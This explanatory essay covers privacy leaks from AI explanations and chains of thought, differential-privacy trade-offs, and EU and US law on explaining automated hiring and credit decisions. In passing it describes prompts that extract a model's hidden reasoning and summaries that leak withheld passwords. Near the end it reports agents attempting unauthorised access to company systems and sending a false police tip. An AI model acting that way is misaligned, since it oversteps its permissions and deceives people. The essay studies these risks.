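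These figures are probably too high for a typical attacker. Ben Hmida and colleagues ran each attack 20 times and reported the best run, and the attacker's own data overlapped with the training set. Without the overlap, the rate for LIME fell from 10.3% to 4.6%, though the rate for SHAP stayed at about 5%. The attack may also have learned partly to tell image sources apart. When the researchers first built it with training images and other images from the same source, it found at most 0.52% for the seven methods they report. The rates were much higher after they took the other images from a different source.

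None of these studies attacked a language model, so the percentages don't apply to the screening model. Shokri and colleagues found that their attack worked better the longer a model had trained and the more it had overfitted. If the same is true of language models, an employer's repeated fine-tuning on a few thousand applications puts past applicants at more risk than pretraining poses to people who wrote ordinary web pages.

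### Training examples as explanations

Attribution scores are indirect evidence about the training data, but some explanations show the data itself by listing the training records that most influenced an answer. An employer using influence functions this way might tell an applicant, "The model rejected you because of these five earlier applicants," and attach their CVs.

An attacker could also submit someone's record to see whether the explanation includes it. If the record was in the training data, it often will, because a training record tends to strongly influence the model's answer about that record. This test can't produce false positives, because the method shows only records from the training data.

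Shokri and colleagues measured how often this happens with simple classifiers trained on about 2,000 records each. When the explanation listed the five most influential records, 63% of hospital patient records appeared in their own explanations, compared with 24% of dog and fish photographs and 21% of census records. By choosing queries carefully, the researchers recovered 1,790 of the 1,800 training photographs. The same method recovered less than 5% of the hospital and census records, but a different method recovered more of them.

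Unusual people were often easier to expose. Children under ten made up only 0.2% of the hospital data, and every one of them appeared in their own explanation. In the census data, 40% of Asian and Pacific Islander people appeared in theirs, about twice the average. A likely reason is that a model has few similar records to learn from, so it depends more on the unusual person's own record. But the rate for Black people in the census data was 16%, below the average. Still, Shokri and colleagues found it troubling that explanations meant partly to protect minorities from biased models could expose them more than other people.

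Influence on a large language model's output is usually spread over many training documents, so a person's own page may not rank first. But the document that does rank first is real, and the people named in it have not agreed to appear in a rejection letter sent to a stranger.

### User data in reasoning text

Few chatbots show attribution scores, but many show a chain of thought or a summary of it. Explanations of language model outputs probably expose private information mainly through this text.

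In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) studied models acting as personal assistants. They invented 20 users, each with 26 details such as name, age and health conditions, and asked the models whether to share a given detail in one of eight situations. For example, sharing a user's age is appropriate for a doctor's appointment but not for a restaurant booking. They told the models to use placeholders instead of personal details in their reasoning.

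The models almost never followed this instruction. Seven of the eight reasoning models used a placeholder in about 1% of their chains of thought or fewer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 5%. Between 19% and 78% of each model's chains contained at least one real detail, and for most models the share was about half. Green and colleagues read 100 of the leaking chains and found that about three quarters of the leaks were simple recall. For example, a model deciding whether to share the user's age would begin by writing down the age.

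The reasoning did not always stay hidden. On average, the models continued reasoning in the answer in 5.6% of cases. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 used the placeholder correctly and refused to give the user's age, but then began reasoning again in the answer and stated that the user was 41. Outsiders can also try to extract the reasoning. When Green and colleagues added an instruction to repeat the reasoning, the output in 24.7% of cases contained at least one detail that a similar attack on the prompt had missed.

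Longer reasoning made the models' answers leak less private information but made their chains of thought leak more. The researchers forced three models to keep reasoning by replacing the end of their reasoning with words such as "Wait". As the reasoning grew from 175 tokens to 1,050, the share of answers that leaked nothing rose by about 10 percentage points, but the share of chains that contained a private detail rose by about 12 points. The models also withheld more of the details that they should have shared, which suggests that they became more cautious about sharing anything. An auditor who read only the answers would conclude that longer reasoning had improved privacy.

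The same researchers also used AgentDAM, a 2025 benchmark in which an AI agent carries out tasks on simulated shopping, Reddit and GitLab sites. They checked the agent's reasoning and its output separately for leaks. Models that reasoned completed more tasks than ordinary models in almost every comparison, but they weren't consistently better at protecting privacy. Models trained to reason also leaked more in their chains of thought than ordinary models prompted to think step by step.

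All of these models were open, the users were invented, and most of the tests used a single question. A company might train its own models to reveal less private information, or show only a summary of what they write.

### Secrets in the summaries

Summaries of a model's reasoning can also leak private information. For *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 scenarios in which a model must reveal a secret only to someone who gives the right password, and must never reveal the password itself. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly refused every time a user asked directly without giving the password. But the summaries of its reasoning, which Google makes available to developers, often contained the password.

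In one scenario, the secret was a campfire story and the user claimed to have forgotten the password. The model politely declined in its answer, but the summary included the story's name, the password and an explanation that the model could not share the story without it. Anyone who could read the summary could copy the password into the next message.

The secrets in these scenarios weren't personal data, but a model that reads CVs also has a prompt full of information that only some people should see. "You didn't give the password" would have explained the refusal completely and faithfully without leaking the password. The applicant's case is harder because, if the cancer treatment caused the rejection, a faithful explanation has to mention it, which reveals the illness to everyone who reads the explanation.

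### Signs of training data in reasoning text

Reasoning text can also expose people in the training data, even if it quotes nothing from them. In *When Reasoning Leaks Membership*, Hu, Shang and colleagues (2026) gave four models short passages from books and research papers and asked whether they recognised each passage and what word came next. The models' reasoning tended to read like recall when a passage was familiar and to contain more guesses and alternatives when it was not. For example, given a passage from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* in which the Mock Turtle sighs, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that the Mock Turtle was about to describe the Lobster Quadrille.

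Counting words such as "wait" and "maybe" gave unreliable results, so the researchers used a program that converts each piece of reasoning into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then measured whether each piece was closer to the models' reasoning about famous proverbs or about vague invented ones. Across the four models, this method identified an average of 25% of the passages from books that the researchers believed were in the training data, at a false positive rate of 5%. The best method that ignored the reasoning identified about 9%. Combining the results for all the passages from a book raised the figure to 68%.

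For Claude Sonnet 4, the method identified 12% of the book passages from the final answers alone and 22% from the reasoning, so the reasoning added to what the answers leaked. Showing only a summary of the reasoning didn't reliably prevent this. For GPT-5 mini, which provides such summaries, the method identified only 8% of the passages from research papers but 27% of those from books.

These results probably overstate how well the method detects training data. The unfamiliar passages all came from works published after May 2025, so a model might be less confident about them because the subject or style is new. The companies don't publish their training data, so for their models the researchers had to rely on lists of books from earlier studies. A model could also recognise *Alice* from quotations and reviews without having trained on the book.

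A CV is copied and quoted far less than a well-known book, so it should be much harder to detect. The risk would be greater if the employer had fine-tuned the model on old applications, because somebody could submit a former applicant's CV and check the reasoning for signs that it was in the training data. Hu and colleagues didn't test personal records or models fine-tuned in this way.

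## What does protecting privacy cost the explanation?

An employer could protect the applicant's medical history by leaving the cancer treatment out of the explanation. But if the treatment led to the rejection, the explanation would no longer be faithful. The employer could instead add random noise to the explanation, train the model in a way that limits what it retains about any one person, or control who reads it. These measures protect different people and have different drawbacks.

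### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change what a system releases. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in one record, *M* a procedure with some randomness in it, such as training a model, and *S* any set of possible results. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, use the standard definition:

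Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure. If ε is 1, adding one person's record can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely, ignoring δ. A result that would occur 10% of the time without the record can occur at most about 27% of the time with it. If ε is 8, the limit rises to almost 3,000 times as likely.

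The same inequality limits membership inference. An attacker's true positive rate can be at most exp(ε) times the false positive rate, plus δ. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attacker can find at most 0.27% of the training records if ε is 1. If ε is 8, the limit is above 100%, so it doesn't constrain the attacker at that rate. Manna and Sett note that companies often use values of ε above 7, and that recent work suggests these can still stop existing attacks.

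Developers usually apply differential privacy during training, with a method called DP-SGD. At each step, the program calculates a separate gradient *g*ᵢ for each of the *B* examples in a batch, shrinks any gradient longer than a limit *C*, and adds noise to the total:

*g* = (1/*B*) × [ Σ *g*ᵢ × min(1, *C*/‖*g*ᵢ‖) + noise ]

Anything computed from the finished model alone, including attribution scores, has the same protection. The protection doesn't extend to an explanation that uses the training data, such as a list of similar past applicants. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that it also doesn't cover the input being explained. An applicant's CV, for example, isn't covered because the model processes it only after training.

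### Noise in the explanation

Protecting the CV with differential privacy requires adding noise to the explanation. Suppose the career gap has an attribution score of 0.30 and a spelling mistake has a score of 0.20. The software adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 to each. If it adds −0.08 to the first and 0.07 to the second, the applicant receives scores of 0.22 and 0.27 and concludes that the spelling mistake mattered more. With this much noise, the order would reverse about 24% of the time.

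A strict guarantee would take far more noise. A score can range from −1 to 1, so hiding the CV's effect on even one score with ε at 1 would take noise with a standard deviation of about 2.8 by the standard method, which would make the score useless.

The noise also differs each time, so the same applicant could get a different explanation on every request. An applicant or an attacker who could ask 100 times could average most of the noise away. The employer can prevent this by saving the first noisy explanation and always returning it, but then the applicant only ever sees the order which that noise produced.

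DeepLeak, the study of 15 explanation methods for image classifiers, also tested defences that reduce leakage but offer no formal guarantee. Ben Hmida and colleagues adjusted each method's settings. If a method had none, they capped extreme scores, set small ones to zero and added noise. They report that leakage fell by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost at most about 3.3% of their quality on average.

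Quality here means stability, which is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Stability is a weak test, because an explanation that was identical for every picture would be perfectly stable. In one test on road signs, adding noise alone improved the measured stability of a gradient method by 88%. So the 3.3% figure doesn't show that the explanations stayed faithful.

### Noise in training

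Private training changes the model but not the explanation method. Huang and colleagues found that private fine-tuning greatly weakened their attacks on image classifiers while accuracy stayed high, but they didn't measure its effect on the explanations. In the DeepLeak comparison, private training with ε between 8 and 10 reduced accuracy by 2.5% to 10%. It stopped most of the attacks but barely affected the one on Anchors, which still found 42% of the CIFAR-10 training images, down from 45%. At such a high ε, the privacy guarantee is too weak to rule this out. The attack may also have worked partly by telling image sources apart, which private training wouldn't prevent.

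To test how privacy protection affects explanations, Manna and Sett trained three kinds of network to detect tuberculosis and pneumonia in chest X-rays, once normally and once at each of six values of ε from 0.4 to 10. The private models were nearly as accurate as the ordinary ones in almost all cases. But when a private model and an ordinary one gave the same diagnosis, their explanations had little in common. For two of the five explanation methods, more than 45% of the scores had opposite signs. For the other three, the average rank correlation never exceeded 0.32 out of a possible 1.

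Manna and Sett conclude that these methods don't suit private models. Their results could also mean that the private model uses different parts of the image and that its explanations describe this correctly. Separately trained models often have different explanations even without any noise. The study establishes that a hospital can't use explanations from one of the models to account for the other's diagnoses.

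*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* cites a study in which explanations became severely less faithful after private training, across many kinds of model and data. *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (2020) found that, at a privacy budget of ε = 0.5, the explanation scores for a face classifier looked random, apparently because the classifier's predictions were no better than guesses.

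For text, Dhaini, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025), in *When Explainability Meets Privacy*, privatised the data before training. One of their methods replaces each word at random, favouring words with similar meanings. They fine-tuned five small classifiers on the altered texts and combined accuracy and faithfulness into a score from 0 to 1:

| Training texts | News articles | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
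| Original | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Altered, ε = 1 per word | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Altered, ε = 3 per word | 0.83 | 0.48 |

Strict privacy protection made the explanations worse on both datasets. The apparent improvement on the news dataset at ε = 3 may be due to chance, because scores for the original texts varied a lot between models. That setting also protects a whole article much less than a single word, because the limits on privacy loss for each word add up.

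### Language models with private training

Private training is much harder for large language models. When Google released VaultGemma in September 2025, it was the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy throughout, and it had only one billion weights. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The team gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it produced the next 50. They detected no memorization, although every earlier Gemma model they tested had shown some.

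The guarantee applies to each sequence, not each person. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. With seven copies, the permitted factor grows from exp(2), about 7, to exp(14), about 1.2 million.

VaultGemma performs about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. It scored 11% on a trivia test, while a Gemma 3 model with the same number of weights scored 40%. VaultGemma also makes more false statements. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, Wikipedia supported an average of 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4% of Gemma 3's. VaultGemma did no better than a 2019 version of GPT-2, which predates all of those Wikipedia articles.

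In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts. With ε at 13 or below, the model failed to learn a fact even after 900 repetitions. They didn't test explanations, but a self-explanation is also text that the model generates, so a model that fabricates more facts may well also fabricate more of the reasons it gives for its outputs.

Private training also conflicts by definition with training-data attribution, which measures how much one document changed an output, because differential privacy limits that influence. If it works well, no single document can explain much. But differential privacy probably wouldn't remove the association between career gaps and unreliability, because a pattern repeated across a million documents doesn't depend on any one of them. The applicant could face the same bias and have even less chance of tracing it.

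### Redaction

Redaction removes private details from a text. The employer's software could shorten "an eighteen-month gap for cancer treatment" to "an eighteen-month gap" before the manager reads the model's reasoning. The explanation is still faithful if the model responded only to the gap, but if it responded to the cancer, the explanation is misleading and the manager has no way to notice.

It is usually better to redact the illness from the CV before the model reads it. The model then can't respond to the illness or mention it, so the explanation can be both private and complete. This doesn't work when the model needs the detail, as a medical assistant would. The gap in the CV may also still suggest an illness.

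### Hidden and summarised reasoning

Companies that sell access to models have increasingly hidden the raw chain of thought. Anthropic's practice changed within two years:

| Claude models | What developers receive |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | The raw reasoning, with some harmful passages encrypted |
| Claude 4 models (2025) | A summary |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 (late 2026) | Nothing by default, or a summary on request |

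Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) justified showing the model's raw reasoning by saying it would help users check answers and help researchers spot deception. It also warned that people could use the reasoning to get around the model's safeguards, and that a model that learned its reasoning was on display might hide some of it. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) records the later switch to summaries. Anthropic's current developer guide, *Thinking*, says the summaries are for "preventing misuse" and warns that recent models may refuse requests to put their reasoning in the answer.

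Developers also worry that a competitor could train its own model on the raw reasoning. OpenAI cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the reasoning of its o1 model in 2024. In studies described earlier, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash provided summaries of their reasoning, while anyone running an open model such as DeepSeek R1 could read its full reasoning.

None of these reasons concerns the privacy of the people mentioned in the prompt, and summaries don't reliably protect them. Gemini's summaries revealed passwords that its answers had withheld. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025), a review of 57 studies, distinguishes information that is valuable to an organisation from information that is sensitive for an individual. Hiding the cancer treatment from the manager protects the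 applicant's privacy, but hiding it from the applicant does not. Withholding the employer's instructions to the model protects only the employer.

A summary can also omit the real reason even when the raw reasoning includes it. Suppose the gap affected 100 verdicts, the raw reasoning mentioned it in 40, and the summaries kept three quarters of those mentions. Only 30 summaries would mention the gap. According to Anthropic's guide, summaries preserve the key ideas, but a decisive remark about a gap may take up only a few words in 2,000 tokens and not look like a key idea.

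A different model writes the summary, and the reasoning model never receives it, so editing the summary can't change the verdict. The engineer therefore can't test whether the verdict depends on the reasoning, but can still edit the CV and check whether the verdict changes as the summary implies.

### The cost to small groups

Private training can reduce a model's accuracy more for some people than for others. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained a model to recognise handwritten digits with only 500 examples of the digit 8, about a tenth of the usual number. Accuracy with ordinary training was 97% on 8s and 99% on 2s, compared with 77% on 8s and 98% on 2s with private training.

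A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, so the model depended heavily on each one. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient for 8s was about four times as long as for common digits. If the limit is 1, DP-SGD cuts a gradient of length 3 to a third of its length and a gradient of length 12 to a twelfth. Clipping alone lowered accuracy on 8s to 93%, and noise caused most of the remaining loss. A classifier of tweets showed the same pattern, with accuracy falling much more for African American English than for Standard American English.

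Later studies found the effect less regular. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reproduced a large accuracy loss for a rare class but found that minorities didn't always lose more accuracy on two datasets about people. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) reports that the result depends on how fairness is measured, and that unequal accuracy is the most consistent harm. Better training settings only sometimes removed the inequality. *Does Differential Privacy Impact Bias in Pretrained NLP Models?* (Islam, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that private fine-tuning of language models can increase bias against protected groups, depending partly on the data.

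So an employer can't assume that private training will hurt minority applicants, but it has good reason to check. Unusual people are often the easiest to expose through explanations that show training records, and they may also be harmed most by private training. One remedy in *SoK* (2023), a survey of fairness, interpretability and privacy, is to give each group its own clipping limit, which requires the developer to know which group each person belongs to.

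### Testing for discrimination without exposing people

Checks for discrimination need the same information, because testing a model by changing the names on CVs can miss that it rejects more women for their career gaps. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows organisations to process data on race, religion and health only under certain exceptions. An employer that collects none of this data may easily comply with that rule but never discover that its model discriminates.

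Publishing totals instead of individual records helps a great deal, because noise that would ruin one person's explanation barely changes a large group's total. Suppose the model rejected 45 of 120 women. Protecting each woman's verdict at ε = 1 requires noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 rejections, which typically moves the 37.5% rejection rate by about 1.2 percentage points. For a minority group with 12 applicants, the same noise moves the rate by about 12 points, enough to hide serious discrimination, so the employer would have to combine several rounds of hiring to get a reliable rate.

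Someone still has to calculate the totals, and an employer could publish only those that make it look fair. An outside auditor could hold the sensitive data, run the model and release only the results. This moves the privacy risk to the auditor without removing it, so the auditor needs strict limits on how long it keeps the records and who can read them.

Access can also depend on a person's role. In the system that Manna and Sett propose for chest X-rays, a doctor receives the image, the prediction and the explanation first, and the patient gets the result only after the doctor has approved both the prediction and the explanation. For the hiring model, the employer could divide access like this:

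| Person | Access |
|---|---|
| Applicant | The full explanation of their own verdict |
| Hiring manager | The verdict and the reasons related to the job |
| Engineer | The model, with invented CVs for testing |
| Auditor | Real CVs and verdicts, with sex and race |
| Public | Rejection rates for large groups |

This arrangement requires no noise in anyone's explanation. Its weakness is that the manager could overrule a rejection based on cancer treatment but isn't supposed to know about the treatment. A personnel officer could instead remove any mention of the illness from the CV, run the model again and give the manager only the new result.

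## What must be explained to a person by law, and what may be withheld?

Laws on automated decisions usually entitle people to an explanation so that they can argue about whether the decision was justified. The explanation should be faithful to serve that purpose, but it is less clear whether the laws require faithfulness, because they rarely describe explanations in those terms.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

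Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

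The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of an automated decision, so an employer whose software rejects applicants by itself is covered. The employer may still be covered if a recruiter has to click "approve". In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, as Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. By the same reasoning, a hiring decision is probably still automated if the recruiter approves whatever the model recommends, but probably not if the recruiter reads every CV and often disagrees with the model.

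### The Dun & Bradstreet case

The main ruling on what a company must explain came from the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment, and the company objected that this would reveal a trade secret.

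In 2019 an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had neither explained the score adequately nor properly justified withholding an explanation. The company had told CK that it gave certain facts about her "equal weighting". It also gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, Vienna's city council decided that the company had already done enough. She challenged that decision, and the court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

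An expert appointed by the Vienna court recommended giving CK the data used, the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

The Court of Justice chose a different standard in February 2025. It held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation", mainly so that they can contest the decision. The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in concise and plain language. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't use it. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would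 have changed the result.

A language model's equivalent of the formula is billions of weights, and sending them to the applicant would be useless and would fail the legal test. The Court suggests a counterfactual explanation, which the engineer has already produced by editing the CV. The employer could write: "Without the eighteen-month gap, your chance of rejection would have been 21% instead of 62%." An employer that rents its model can also write this, because it only has to run the model.

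The judgment doesn't fully settle what that letter must contain. The software drew "reject" at random from the model's probabilities, and the draw seems to be part of the procedure actually applied. If so, the employer should also tell the applicant that the same CV would have passed in about 38 of 100 runs. The Court had no reason to consider this, because nothing in the case suggested that CK's score involved chance.

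There may also be several true counterfactuals. The hypothetical bank that favoured one group could truthfully tell a customer that doubling their income would have secured the loan, without mentioning the customer's group. The Court makes this omission harder by requiring an explanation that lets people understand which of their data the company used, but it gave no rule for choosing among counterfactuals.

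### Who decides what stays secret

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much of it the person receives. An Austrian law generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exception.

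Suppose the employer instructs the model to treat gaps as a warning sign and calls the prompt a trade secret. The authority could read the prompt and let the employer keep its wording private, but require the employer to tell the applicant about the instruction. The same procedure would apply if the employer wanted to explain a rejection by listing the five most influential earlier applicants. The employer should send their CVs to the authority, not to the applicant.

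The Vienna court had also asked whether a person must receive enough information to check that the explanation is accurate. The Court's answer contains no such requirement, so CK is entitled to a description of what the company really did, but she may have to trust that it is accurate. A data protection authority can check more easily, because Article 58 of the GDPR lets it demand all the information it needs for its work. It could presumably ask the employer to rerun the model on edited CVs.

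Someone other than the employer needs that power, because a faithful explanation can incriminate the employer. Article 22(4) generally forbids automated decisions based on health data, with narrow exceptions such as explicit consent. If the applicant's cancer treatment contributed to the rejection, an honest letter could be evidence that the employer broke the law, so the employer has a motive to cite "no budget experience" instead.

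### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right does not apply to decisions with real human involvement. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further and covers decisions an organisation makes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system, whether or not a person takes part. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, applies to the systems listed in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. DLA Piper's *The Digital AI Omnibus* confirms that the high-risk category includes tools for recruitment and candidate selection.

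The organisation using the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The employer would have to disclose, for example, whether the recruiter saw only the model's verdict or read the CV first. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. But Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. According to an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, its practical effect is likely to be limited for this reason, and because it covers only high-risk systems. That seems too pessimistic about recruitment, where a person often makes the final decision and the GDPR right may not apply.

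It is hard to tell whether Article 86 applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems just before they were due to begin. For Annex III systems, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus didn't postpone. The general starting date is still 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

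One reading is that people have had the Article 86 right since August, because the amended dates in Holistic AI's *Article 113* list the postponed provisions and Article 86 isn't among them. The other is that the right can't apply yet, because it covers only systems legally classified as high-risk and the classification rules have been postponed. The second reading seems somewhat more likely to prevail, but an applicant could reasonably argue for the first.

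Many existing systems may be exempt anyway. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's guide for employers, says the act won't cover high-risk systems already in use before 2 December 2027 unless their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. An employer that introduced its screening software in November 2027 and left it unchanged might never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86. But replacing the underlying language model could well count as a significant change, and employers may do that often.

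### Credit refusals in the United States

Since long before language models, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled people in the United States who are refused credit to a statement of specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, the lender must give the principal reasons, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The regulation's official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

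The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) explained what this meant for complex models in Circular 2022-03. The circular dealt with creditors that use complex algorithms, including AI, in any aspect of their credit decisions, according to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault. The bureau said lenders may not use a model so opaque that they can't give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. In a later circular, it warned lenders not to pick a reason from the official sample form if it wasn't the real one.

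The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew 67 guidance documents on 12 May 2025, including both circulars. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* lists the circular on complex algorithms, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the one on sample forms. The notice didn't dispute what the documents said, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) described the withdrawal as not necessarily final.

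Lenders must still give specific reasons, because the act and the regulation require it. But the bureau no longer endorses its clearest statement that complexity is no excuse for failing to do so. In the EU, by contrast, a binding judgment now supports the same principle.

### Colorado's new law

Unlike the credit rules, a Colorado law, SB 26-189, will help someone who applied for a warehouse job. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, and it covers consequential decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It replaces a broader 2024 law that never took effect. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the change as a move from broad governance duties to notice, record-keeping and human review.

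Colorado's AI law applies to automated tools that "materially influence" a decision, so employers can't avoid it just by having a person approve the result. Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* confirms that it covers hiring, promotion and pay. Particle News' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* reports that employers have 30 days after an adverse decision to explain it in plain language. They must also keep records for three years. Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation.

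According to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*, Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January that clarify the disclosure requirements. How detailed the explanation has to be may depend on those rules.

### Would the model's own reason be enough?

Suppose the employer asks the model why it rejected the applicant and copies the answer, "no budget experience", into a letter. The engineer's test showed that budget experience had no effect on the verdict. Here is how the letter would probably fare:

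| Rule | Does it help this applicant in December 2026? | Is the letter enough? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | Yes, in the EU, if the model in effect decides | No, because the model didn't apply this reason |
| AI Act Article 86 | Doubtful before December 2027 | No, because it omits the model's role |
| US credit rules | No, they cover only credit | No, if a lender sent a similar letter |
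| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Not until January 2027 | Unclear |

The letter does meet the requirements of form, because it is short, clear and polite. Language models are very good at producing such text, which is a problem for enforcement. An official can tell whether a letter is intelligible by reading it, but has to test the model to find out whether the letter is true. An overworked authority may end up enforcing only the requirement that letters be intelligible.

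The employer could use the model's answer as a first draft. If the answer had cited the career gap, and the engineer had confirmed this by editing the CV, the letter would satisfy the GDPR much better. It would be lawful only because the engineer had tested the explanation. For Article 86, the employer itself would have to explain the model's role, because the model has no information about how the recruiter used its assessment.

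So the GDPR and the US credit rules both require explanations to be faithful, but mostly in the weaker sense of identifying the facts that made a difference. Neither requires a company to trace the model's internal computation. Under the US rules, a lender could give "gap in employment" as the reason without saying whether its model associated the gap with unreliability or with parenthood. The GDPR is less clear. The word "principles" could cover that association, and the applicant can hardly contest a penalty for parenthood without knowing about it. But the Court also thought that a counterfactual might be enough, and "without the gap you would probably have advanced" is true in either case.

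### Does accountability need readable reasoning?

In the hiring case, somebody can rerun the model to find out what affected the result. Finding this out is harder when an AI agent has worked by itself for days and done something illegal. Winter and O'Keefe (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers shouldn't make AI more capable in ways that make it harder to scrutinise. The article opens with incidents from 2026. In one, OpenAI's agents spent several days trying to gain unauthorised access to the systems of OpenAI itself and of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In another, Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department.

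When a person causes harm, a court wants to know what they knew and intended, since that can separate a crime from an accident. When an AI agent causes harm, a readable chain of thought is useful evidence on the same question, and it may also show whether the developer could have foreseen the harm. This evidence is becoming scarcer as models solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing agents to obey human laws. It would be difficult to check whether developers had achieved this if an agent's reasons for obeying or disobeying were hidden.

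The contrary view is that the law has always worked without access to anyone's reasoning. Future of Citizenship's *Mens ReAI*, a blog post on whether AI can have legal intent, notes that courts infer human intent from outward evidence such as writing and speech, and almost never measure mental states. R Street Institute's *How (and how not to) fix AI* supports transparency for risk-assessment tools in criminal justice, but doubts that transparency reveals much about how advanced systems work. On this view, lawmakers should worry less about how a system works and require good records, outside testing and a real chance to contest decisions.

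The comparison with human intent partly supports the other side, because a chain of thought is the closest thing an AI agent has to a private notebook. Investigators would be foolish to ignore it, but they can't assume it is complete, since models often leave out hints that changed their answers. A plan to break into a server is strong evidence if it appears in the chain of thought, but its absence is only weak evidence of innocence.

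LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, observes that state laws require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what evidence they must keep. Colorado's three-year record-keeping rule would help the applicant only if the employer kept the CV, the full prompt, and the exact model version and settings, all of which a tester needs. The provider would also have to keep that version available. If it retired the model after a year, the records would still show the model's answer for the other two years, but a tester could no longer find out what would have changed it.

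The case for records and testing is stronger in hiring, where reruns are easy and, across many CVs, can reveal discrimination that no single explanation would. The Digital Omnibus makes such testing somewhat easier by letting companies process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. For a break-in that lasted several days, a rerun may go differently from the start, and the agent's written reasoning may be the best evidence of what it was trying to do.

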